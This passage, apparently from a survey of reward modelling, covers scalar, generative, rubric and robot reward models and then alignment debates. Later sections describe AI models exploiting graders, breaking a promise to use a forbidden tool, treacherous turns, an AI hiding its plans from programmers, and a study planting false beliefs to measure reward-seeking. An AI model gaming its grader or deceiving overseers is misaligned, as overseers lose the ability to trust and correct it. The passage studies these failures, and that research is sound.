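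Human judgments still provide most of these targets, while the pretrained model supplies the ability to read, reason and explain. The largest human source is in the HelpSteer3 collection, whose *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset contains more than 40,000 human-annotated samples. Some researchers also try to do without the labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes a judge that trains on the consistency of its own verdicts, with no human annotation.

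Generating the extra text takes a lot of computation. The policy in *Nemotron 3 Nano* generates 16 replies to each prompt. A scalar model would score each reply once, but a judge that compares every pair needs 120 comparisons, each with its own reasoning. NVIDIA arranged the replies in a circle and compared only neighbors, which takes 16 comparisons and shows each reply once as the first of a pair and once as the second. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* went back to comparing every pair to get a better signal. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines scalar and generative scoring to save computation.

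### A head-to-head test

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained scalar and generative reward models on the same 40,500 human preferences and the same Llama backbones, then used them to train an 8B Llama policy. The generative models were clearly better at picking the preferred reply on standard tests, but this advantage mostly disappeared in RL.

Wang and colleagues blamed the way developers turn verdicts into rewards. Developers usually use the probability of the winning letter, but after a judge has reasoned to a verdict, that probability is often close to 0 or 1. A slightly better reply and a much better one therefore get nearly the same reward. They instead compared each reply with a fixed set of "anchor" replies from a reference policy and counted its wins, so a reply that beats six of eight anchors gets twice the reward of one that beats three.

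The table gives results for 8B reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers. The first two tests measure chat quality, and the last is a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 |
| DPO | 29.8 | 7.0 | 39.6 |
| RL with a scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 |
| RL with a generative model, using probabilities | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 |
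| RL with a generative model, counting wins | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 |
| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 |

Switching from a scalar model to a generative one raised the AlpacaEval score by 2.6 points and lowered the mathematics score by 0.8. Counting wins then added more than the switch had. The method in the last row needs 512 written judgments per prompt, from eight replies, eight anchors and eight votes, whereas a scalar model scores eight texts.

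The comparison isn't quite fair to the scalar model, because the generative models also learned from annotators' written explanations, which a scalar model can't use. The main results also don't include a scalar model with its scores converted into wins against the same anchors, so some of the gain may come from counting wins rather than from the judge. Language models grade the two chat tests, and this could favor policies that another language model trained. However, the win-counting policy also improved on the mathematics problems, which have definite answers.

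### Does reasoning make a better teacher?

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether judges that reason also train better policies. They used creative writing, where no program can check the answer. They trained a 32B "gold" judge on votes on Reddit stories, then used it to label story pairs for smaller judges. Half of the smaller judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and the other half gave only a single-letter verdict. The researchers then trained policies with each smaller judge using online DPO and had the gold judge rate the results.

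The reasoning judges agreed with the gold labels more often than the letter-only judges at every size, but the policy trained by the letter-only judge reached a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, the policies trained by letter-only judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, which means winning about two comparisons out of three. In one case, further training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the later version trained a worse policy.

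The gold judge was itself a letter-only model, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the letter-only judges. When a different language model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the letter-only policy's story in 42, close to an even split. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that reasoning harms a judge, but better evidence that accuracy on a fixed test doesn't predict how well a judge will train a policy, which fits the PPO results of Malik and colleagues.

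A high gold rating didn't guarantee variety. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best letter-only policy began with the same line. Using a judge larger than the policy helped raise the rating. For a 4B policy, replacing a 4B letter-only judge with a 14B one raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. In 2022, by contrast, OpenAI had found a 6B reward model good enough for a 175B policy.

### Checkable answers

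Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the result. In one task in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the policy must produce data in a required format, and a program gives a reward only if the format is exactly right. In another, the policy works in a simulated office with five databases and 26 tools for jobs such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. A program carries out the policy's actions and compares the resulting databases with the correct final state.

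No part of the reward is learned from human comparisons, although someone still has to design the tasks and checks. Pretraining matters only through its effect on the policy, which must solve some tasks by itself before it can receive any reward. Computing the reward requires running code and databases, but it avoids the errors of a learned reward model.

But the reward covers only what the program checks. For simplicity, NVIDIA's format check doesn't test whether the content makes sense, so well-formatted nonsense would get the full reward. The table-cleaning robot had the same problem, which is one reason NVIDIA follows this stage with RLHF.

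Developers can also use comparisons to capture what a check misses. Two programs may both pass every test although one is much better written. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on coding agents, groups attempts by outcome and compares attempts within each group. It then uses the 1952 Bradley-Terry rule to fit a score to each attempt directly, without training a network to predict it, so there is no reward head. A tournament schedule reduces the number of comparisons for eight attempts from 28 to 20.

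### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model read each request with seven ranked answers and wrote three to five criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. The rubrics stayed fixed during RL. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), a second language model judged the policy's answers on each criterion.

A rubric for a medical question might give a weight of 5 to naming the danger signs, 3 to recommending a doctor and 2 to plain language. If the score is the weighted share of criteria met, an answer that names the danger signs in plain language but doesn't recommend a doctor gets 7 out of 10. The developer can see which criterion lost the 3 points, whereas a scalar model would give only the total. *Open Rubric System* makes this argument for leaving the judge unmodified and keeping the criteria in text that people can edit.

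In the simplest version, a pretrained model supplies both the criteria and the judgments, without directly using human comparisons. Checking each criterion separately takes more computation. *RightDiff* (2026) classes rubric-based reward models as a kind of generative model, and the judge can make the same kinds of mistakes as other generative models.

Some evidence suggests that human comparisons still help. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a model trained on human preferences to write rubrics for research reports. Policies trained with its rubrics did better than those trained with general human-written rubrics or with rubrics from GPT-5. Here, human judgments taught a model which criteria to look for, and another part of the system applied those criteria.

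### Small networks for simulated robots

Research on simulated robots mostly kept the 2017 design. In *PEBBLE* (2021), Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel had the agent seek out unfamiliar situations before anyone labeled its behavior, which gave people more varied clips to compare than random movement would have. Whenever the reward model changed, the program rescored all the agent's stored experience so the agent could keep learning from it.

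The exploration phase, called "unsupervised pre-training", prepared the policy rather than the reward model, which was still an ensemble of small networks that started from random weights. Small networks have probably remained common in this field because the inputs are often joint angles and speeds, and pretraining on text and images provides very little information about these.

### Vision-language models as robot rewards

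Pretraining is better suited to a robot with a camera and an instruction in English. Vision-language models learn from images and text together, so they may already be able to recognize a towel and interpret the word "fold". A developer can show such a model a video of the robot and ask how far the robot got with the task.

This does not work reliably with general-purpose models. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 robot episodes with human-verified scores from 1 to 5, and found none that did well across all tasks. They then trained 4B and 8B models on 45,000 scored episodes. Public robot data consists mostly of successes, so they created failure examples by pairing a successful video with the wrong instruction or by cutting the video short. Their two models ranked first and fourth, ahead of much larger ones. When they trained a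 real robot, the 8B model's rewards worked better than those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 but not as well as rewards from people.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons to this approach. It starts from a 4B Qwen3 vision-language model and inserts a special token after each video frame. One small network uses the vectors at these tokens to estimate progress from 0 to 1, and another uses them to predict whether the task is complete. Another token comes after a second video, and a third small network uses its vector to predict which of the two videos shows the better attempt. Like the Atari reward network, the model gives a reward at every step, but it predicts comparisons with a separate output instead of computing them from the sum of those rewards.

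The training set has more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. A program made the pairs without hand labeling. It matched successes with failures, correct tasks with incorrect ones, and normal videos with versions that run partly backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work.

The researchers measured how well the model's scores ranked failed, partial and successful attempts in recordings of scenes that were not in its training data (Kendall correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Training on progress alone gave a correlation of 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The better RoboReward model scored 0.50.

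Robometer's rewards also worked on a real robot arm. With them, a pretrained robot policy improved from 20% to 85% success on one task in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% with RoboReward's rewards. On a two-stage task, Robometer's rewards raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward's left it at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference on the second task (14 successes against 4) is more convincing than the difference on the first (17 against 11).

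### Does pretraining now help robots too?

Liang and colleagues tested how much pretraining matters by replacing the pretrained backbone with a 500-million-parameter transformer and training it on the same data. The ranking score on unseen scenes fell from 0.64 to 0.01. The replacement was also one-eighth the size and had a different architecture, so pretraining may not explain the whole drop. But a fall to chance level, even after training on a million recordings, suggests that pretraining matters a great deal.

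General pretraining was not enough by itself. The researchers also fine-tuned models on a new set of 11,000 robot recordings. The plain Qwen3 vision-language model had a ranking score of 0.10, while Robometer, which added the robot training to the same backbone, scored 0.80. Extra training on forum votes had similarly helped text reward models when labels were scarce, though by much less.

Language instructions also introduce a weakness that the 2017 networks, which received no instruction, did not have. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can give contradictory rewards for the same recording when someone rephrases the instruction.

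Pretraining now helps robot reward models that take video and instructions as input, as it did reward models for text. Unlike the network trained on CIFAR photographs in 2018, today's models were trained on examples of many of the kinds of objects and actions they score. There is still no comparable evidence that pretraining helps when simulated robots are described only by joint angles and speeds.

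## How did alignment researchers' account of reward learning change?

The move to pretrained models also changed what some alignment researchers thought reward learning was for. (Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend.) In 2017 they described it as a way to communicate a goal to an agent that knew nothing about it. In 2021 some of them were asking how to get a language model to use knowledge it already had. Others thought the hardest problem had not changed.

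### Communicating a goal

Christiano and colleagues wrote that people need "to communicate complex goals" to RL systems. They treated the table-cleaning robot as a small example of a larger worry, raised by Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others, that an AI system's objective might differ from what people value. They thought that telling agents what people actually want would be a significant step toward addressing that worry.

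In this account, the agent starts with no information about the goal. In the benchmark tasks, it could learn about the goal only from judgments about which of two clips was better. The 2017 paper describes this as a special case of cooperative inverse RL, a framework in which a person and a robot play a game where both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. In the general game, the person can reveal the reward through any action, whereas the contractors could only state preferences, which is a slow way to explain anything complicated.

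### A research agenda built on the reward model

A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a research agenda for creating agents that behave as their users intend. In this approach, a reward model learns from the user's feedback what to achieve, and the agent learns how to achieve it through RL.

Alignment researchers hoped that a correct reward would remove a whole class of safety problems. An agent with a badly chosen objective may resist being switched off, cause damage unrelated to its task, or cheat when nobody is watching. People can recognize all of these as bad, so a reward model could in principle learn to penalize them.

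Leike and colleagues supported this hope with a short proof. They considered the set of all possible histories of observations and actions in which the agent behaves well. If there is at least one such history, they can define a reward that the agent receives every few steps only if its history belongs to this set. An agent that maximizes this reward behaves well. The proof shows that a suitable reward exists, but it doesn't help anyone find one, because the definition requires a way to tell good histories from bad. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that a real reward model would also need enough capacity, a feasible amount of data and correct generalization.

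The agenda assumed that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough. Most people learn what others want, and neural networks had already learned fuzzy concepts such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The agenda also assumed that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. If so, people can train agents to do things that people can't do themselves.

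The second assumption has exceptions. Checking a yes-or-no answer can take as much work as answering the question. Leike and colleagues suggested also asking for an explanation, since people can usually check an explanation more easily than they can produce one.

### When people cannot judge the result

Some results are too technical or too slow for a person to judge. A programmer may be unable to evaluate a long piece of machine code, and a new gene's effects on an ecosystem may take years to appear. For these tasks, Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones.

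Their main example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every reward would take far too long, so the user first trains assistants on smaller jobs, such as summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. An educated person can judge this work directly. The user then judges the novels with the help of the assistants' reports, and these judgments train the agent's reward model. The agent could in turn help evaluate something harder.

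Each round leaves more of the evaluation to machines, so a gap in the evaluation can do a lot of damage. If no assistant reports on the dialogue, the novelist can write any dialogue without losing reward. One suggested remedy is to have one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for anything the list omits.

Mistakes might also build up from round to round. If each round kept only 95% of the reliability of the one before, about 60% would remain after ten rounds. Leike and colleagues hoped that agents trained to look for errors could correct them along the way, but they left the question open.

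They also compared the scheme to a problem in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. In ordinary reward modeling, an agent proposes a behavior x, and the user checks whether it has the desired property φ. This resembles the logical statement

$$\exists x.\ \varphi(x)$$

which says that some x has the property. Finding a round trip that visits every point on a map exactly once is a problem of this kind. It can be very hard to find such a route but easy to check one. Adding an assistant gives

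$$\exists x\, \forall y.\ \varphi(x, y)$$

which can be read as a plan x that survives every objection y. Each further assistant adds another layer, and a few layers can express nearly every statement that mathematicians care about.

The comparison makes the second assumption more plausible, although nobody has proved that finding such solutions is harder than checking them. But human evaluators can get tired or take shortcuts, which isn't a problem when checking a solution against a logical formula. Labelers did so a year later when they rewarded copied summaries, even though judging a summary is much easier than judging a novel.

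Leike and colleagues wrote that the agenda's success was not guaranteed, and that an agent's ability to exploit errors in the reward model was possibly the approach's greatest weakness. They considered only one agent with one user, leaving aside whose preferences an AI system should follow and how to combine conflicting ones.

### Why researchers turned to language

The agenda contained an early version of the later view. Leike and colleagues speculated that alignment might be easier for agents that had already learned to do a broad range of real-world tasks. Such agents might have had to learn about fairness, cooperation and other people's minds. A user could then explain a goal in terms of these concepts, which would take much less effort than teaching the concepts from scratch.

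They suggested pretraining on existing films and prose as one way to do this, and having people annotate the films as another. They estimated that the feature films on the Internet Movie Database total about 500,000 hours. At ten hours of work per hour of film and $10 per hour of work, the annotations would cost about $50 million. Developers later adopted pretraining on text, which needs no annotations.

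They hoped that a reward model that represented the world in words would generalize in ways people could predict and have reasons people could inspect. But they warned that its internal representations might not match short English phrases, and that training it to explain itself could produce rationalizations. They also warned that a network can solve a task in ways no person would expect, so more labels alone might not be enough.

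In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues argued more directly for reward learning in language. Real tasks involve complicated goals, and they called language "a rich medium for expressing value-laden concepts". Conveying what "misleading" means would take many video clips, but a language model's training text already uses the word in thousands of contexts.

Their other reason was that overseers need information from the agent. Recursive reward modeling depends on assistants that can report what they find, and so does debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A simulated robot that can do a backflip can't explain anything to an overseer, so the experiments with cheerful fiction and news summaries were a step toward systems that could help people supervise them.

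Ziegler and colleagues also noted that labelers' approval of a model trained on their own judgments shows that the training worked, but doesn't show that those judgments capture what people really care about. Such training rewards the model for exploiting quirks in the labeling.

In 2017, alignment researchers' main concern was a badly written reward. By 2022, they were also concerned about the training objective that gives a language model most of its knowledge. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues called the language-modeling objective misaligned, because predicting the next token of a web page is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model that has learned to continue web pages may respond to a question with a list of similar questions.

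Ouyang and colleagues claimed to have aligned the model only to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. They did not argue that this group's preferences were the right ones. The labelers followed instructions that OpenAI had written, on prompts that its customers had supplied.

### Getting a model to use what it knows

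Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the new problem in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). GPT-3 had been trained on a vast amount of medical text and could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but someone who asked it about an illness might get an imitation of a random internet user. The task was to get the model to use the abilities it already had.

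Some systems, such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, don't have this gap. AlphaGo Zero plays better than any human, and a program can check whether it has won. No program can check health advice this way, and people who know less than the model may reward a confident answer over a correct one. So human feedback was still part of the method, but its purpose was now to draw out knowledge the model already had. Cotra counted OpenAI's 2020 summarization project as an easier version of this work.

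Cotra also proposed a method for testing progress called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group trains the model, using whatever tools and assistants the researchers can devise, and the more capable group then checks the result. For example, people with no medical training would train a model to give medical advice, and doctors would grade that advice. In the comments on the essay, Cotra agreed that the experts should not take part in training, since the real problem concerns models that no expert can outperform.

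Several readers were not convinced that this would address the hard part of the problem. One compared it to the problem of a business owner who needs a contract but whose lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. People have faced that problem for centuries without finding a good general solution. The same reader thought the most likely failure was a system that looks good to its supervisors but isn't. Another pointed out that people largely agree on what makes medical advice good, but not on what makes an action right. Yudkowsky, an alignment theorist, was more hopeful about finding where in the network the medical knowledge is than about training it further from outside.

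Cotra conceded that the proposal didn't directly address a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well because it knows it is in training and causes harm once training ends. She expected milder forms to appear first, giving researchers who worked with real models a chance to study them. She also thought a significant share of the danger came from more ordinary failures.

### Did language models solve the problem of specifying values?

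If a language model already knows a lot about what people value, some older arguments that alignment is difficult may need revision. Many of these arguments came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a person wishes for their mother to be farther from the center of a building, and the wish comes true when she is thrown out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron.

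GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should make MIRI's researchers somewhat more optimistic.

Barnett's argument is narrower than many readers assumed. He agreed that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to be unable to understand human values, but he thought its researchers had described two separate difficulties: writing a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and making an AI system care about maximizing that function. He considered GPT-4 well on the way to solving the first, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a usable answer. Giving usable answers takes more than understanding human values, since a system that understands them might still lie about them or refuse to answer.

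MIRI's researchers replied that Barnett had misread the old argument. Yudkowsky said he had always expected a superintelligence to predict human approval easily. In his view, the complexity of human values makes alignment hard because all of it has to get into the system's preferences, and predicting approval accurately doesn't put it there. Barnett quotes Soares recalling people saying that an AI could learn about values from Wikipedia but that "the hard bit is in making it care".

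Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked what anyone gains by consulting an AI system rather than a person about values. The history of reward models suggests an answer, which is that a program can judge two million training episodes, far more than a person could, and developers can put the program directly into the training process.

Soares raised a stronger objection, that answering moral questions as well as a person does not show that a system has found goals that stay good when something far more capable than a person pursues them.

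### What the earlier texts support

The old texts partly support both sides. Two passages are clearly about whether an AI system would care about what its designers want. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, states that a system smart enough to work out its designers' goals must also be built to pursue them. It gives the analogy of humans, who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. Yudkowsky's 2016 talk describes an AI system told to produce smiles. The system understands its programmers well enough to know that they would object to its plans, so it hides them.

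But the same agenda calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". The evidence therefore supports Barnett's claim that MIRI regarded both parts as hard, as well as the reply that MIRI never thought solving the first part would be enough.

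The researchers seem to have been surprised that language understanding came well before superintelligence. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a reader's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger later acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected language skills like GPT-3's so early. If language understanding had arrived just before superintelligence, there would have been little time to use it for supervision. Its early arrival is a reason for optimism, even if getting an AI to care about what it understands remains a problem.

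The disagreement is mostly about how much of the difficulty lay in each part. Soares has said that most of it lies in directing a powerful system toward any goal at all. The MIRI agenda and DeepMind's 2018 agenda both used the comparison that nobody can write a rule for recognizing a cat, but a system can learn one from examples. They differed on how far learning from examples would get them.

Reward models can be tested against both standards. OpenAI's summarization model predicted a labeler's choices about as well as another labeler did, so on that task it came close to the human-level judge that Barnett had in mind. But when policies were trained too hard against such models, the true quality of their output fell. As Soares argued, a function can rate ordinary outcomes well and still be unsafe to maximize. Developers address this by limiting how far training moves the policy. That has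 worked for chatbots, but it doesn't show what would happen with a system that pursued the function without limits.

A year later Barnett restated the argument without relying on what MIRI had meant. He wrote that many people around 2015 expected an AI system to follow a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme, but that current language models usually act on what the user intended. The claim about current models fairly describes everyday use.

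Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* questioned another of Yudkowsky and Soares's premises, that an AI system's motivations must closely match human values to be safe. If a looser match is enough, an imperfect reward model is less of a threat. Carlsmith was more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares, but some of the situations they described still alarmed him.

Another participant in the debate over Barnett's essay argued that a model that knows more about the world needs less additional information to pick out human values as its goal, but also less to pick out other goals, such as winning people's approval. The outcome depends on which goal is easier to find through training, and better knowledge doesn't necessarily favor human values.

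### A reward model learns approval, not truth

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu examined this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A person watches through a camera and rewards the system when the diamond appears safe. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The person approves, although the system's model of the vault may show that the diamond is gone.

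The natural solution is to train a second component, a reporter, that takes the system's internal state as input and answers questions about it. People can label the answers only when they know the truth. At least two kinds of reporter fit all of those labels, one that translates the information in that state into answers and one that predicts what a person watching the camera would say.

| Diamond | Camera shows | Honest reporter | Reporter that predicts human answers |
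|---|---|---|---|
| In the vault | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| Stolen | Empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| Stolen | Picture of the diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

Only the last case distinguishes them, and the person labels that case wrong, so more labels from the same person would make the problem worse. This is harder to fix than the small grid network that gave a reward whenever it couldn't see the goal, because a person who noticed that mistake could have corrected it. It is closer to the problem with OpenAI's robot hand, which only appeared to grasp the object because the hand was between the object and the camera.

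The report considered several training methods that might favor the honest reporter, such as penalizing complicated or slow reporters, and looked for a situation in which each method would fail. For example, predicting a person's answer might be simpler than translating the knowledge of a system that uses unfamiliar concepts, and then penalizing complexity would select the wrong reporter.

Recursive reward modeling partly addresses this problem. An assistant could inspect the camera or point out the picture, so that the person gives the right label. The same problem then arises in training the assistant, which also has to learn to be honest from labels that people can supply. The method helps if the assistant's task is easier to judge, as the 2018 agenda assumed.

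A second reply is that the report was about the worst case. Neural networks often generalize in ways people find natural, and honesty may be one of them. Sandwiching can test this on tasks where experts know the truth and the supervisors don't. Cotra expected that techniques that worked across several subjects and skill levels would probably keep working once models were slightly better than the best experts. That is a reasonable guess for small steps, but it is less reassuring for a system that knows far more than any expert, because no one could tell the two reporters apart by checking their answers.

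### Does the policy want the reward?

The objection about approval assumes that the policy will pursue whatever the reward model scores highly. In 2018, Leike and colleagues listed as an advantage of their approach that "if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for". Alex Turner disputed this assumption in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*.

Turner's argument starts from what the reward does in training. In its simplest form, a policy gradient method changes the policy's weights θ by

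$$\Delta\theta \propto R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where a is the action the policy took in situation s and R is the reward that followed. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a larger reward makes a larger change. Nothing in the formula requires the policy to have any idea of R, let alone to want more of it.

Suppose the table-cleaning robot gets a reward each time it puts a plate in the sink. The training update that follows strengthens the computations that led it to move the plate, such as "if there is a plate, pick it up". The robot could also get a high reward by tampering with the computer that records it, but if it never tries this during training, no update strengthens tampering. The robot may end up with habits or goals about plates and sinks, not about reward.

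*ricraz's shortform*, a page of notes on an alignment forum, includes a similar example in which a baby turns around, finds some juice and drinks it. The reward strengthens both the turning and the drinking, and ties them to her sense that the juice is behind her. Over time she acquires many such routines, each linked to a particular kind of situation.

Leike and colleagues had anticipated part of Turner's argument when they described a "reward-result gap", in which a trained agent behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one it received. But they mostly attributed the gap to faults in training, such as rare rewards or too little exploration. Turner's argument applies even when training goes well by the usual measures.

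*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known experiment in which an agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right. It behaved perfectly in training, even though its goal was neither the reward nor the coin.

The reply to Turner is that a capable model can learn about the process that grades it. The strategy "do whatever the grader rewards" works in every training task, while a habit about plates works in only one. If a model starts to use that strategy, training will strengthen it like any other. Turner's argument doesn't rule this out, so whether it happens is an empirical question.

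### Testing whether a model follows its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI point out that a model pursuing the grader's judgment behaves identically to one pursuing the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Because the two are hard to tell apart by observation, they gave models false beliefs that the grader and someone else favored different behavior.

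They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one version of the experiment, the first copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority wants ordinary loops. The second copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

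Here f is the feature, such as a list comprehension. The first rate is how often it appears when the grader G wants it and the other authority D doesn't. The second is how often it appears when D wants it and G doesn't.

If the two copies used comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favor. A model with a general tendency to use comprehensions might use them 90% of the time in both copies, for a gap of zero. A model that followed the other authority's preference would have a negative gap.

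The researchers applied this test to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. As RL went on, the models sided more and more with the grader over the other authorities, which were the user, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. When two of these other authorities conflicted, the gap stayed near zero and changed much less.

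The effect also appeared in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed to finish a task. Whether the late version broke its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the task, while the early version's behavior depended on this much less.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the measurement on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its graders. The trained version's average gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Redwood had also trained Kimi K2.5 to do the same, but judged that it had internalized the habit less strongly, and its gap changed far less. Højmark's team then trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and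 on short Python tasks the test correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

This is good evidence that RL can make a model's behavior depend more on its beliefs about the grader. But it comes from one training run without safety training, and the tasks were scored automatically, so the result may not carry over to a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The test also doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

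Turner's title therefore still holds as a claim about what reward does by definition, and the small gap in early versions fits that claim well. It looks weaker than it did in 2022 as a forecast that models will not come to pursue reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could produce several similar motivations, that caring about reward is only one of them, and that their risks differ.

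A model can also exploit a grader without seeking its approval. For example, it may habitually skip difficult software tests without ever considering who grades them. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, might behave impeccably as long as it expects the grader to reward this. Such a model could also do well on alignment tests, which makes good results harder to interpret. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and detected awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, although a model can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

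If the policy adopts the goal that the reward model describes, improving the reward model improves the policy's goal. If the policy instead learns behaviors that happened to earn reward, as in the coin game, even a perfect reward model may not be enough. If it pursues approval, it may behave well only where it predicts it will be graded.

### Did work on RLHF make AI safer?

Researchers also disagreed about whether alignment researchers should have developed RLHF. A method that makes models more useful attracts money to AI, and the people most worried about advanced AI had done much of the early work on RLHF.

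Cotra considered this objection in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. She guessed that projects using human demonstrations and feedback received at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year, within about a factor of ten of spending on other alignment research. Total spending on AI was far larger. She also thought that companies would put less effort into supervising models that know more than their supervisors, so researchers concerned about safety could still make a difference there.

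She conceded that an impressive demonstration is more likely to attract investment than a written argument, which made her somewhat less enthusiastic. One reader replied that the small amount of money was little comfort, because alignment researchers' work might be closer to what advanced AI requires than most commercial work is, and so might speed up AI development more per dollar.

Christiano assessed his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay from January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He had worked on RLHF because it was the simplest way to train models on human evaluations, and he thought researchers needed it to work before they could try methods in which AI systems help people evaluate. He believed RLHF's commercial effect had been modest, since training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that the research had done more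 good than harm. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed. He thought RLHF had helped make ChatGPT a success, and that ChatGPT had greatly increased investment and competition in AI.

InstructGPT's results count somewhat against Christiano on the narrower point, because labelers clearly preferred the model trained with RLHF to one that had only imitated examples. It is unknown how much of ChatGPT's success depended on that difference, and other companies might have developed the method soon anyway. Cotra had guessed that, without Christiano, a project as good as OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries would probably have appeared about a year later. If that is right, alignment researchers and everyone who wanted to sell the method gained about a year of experience with it.
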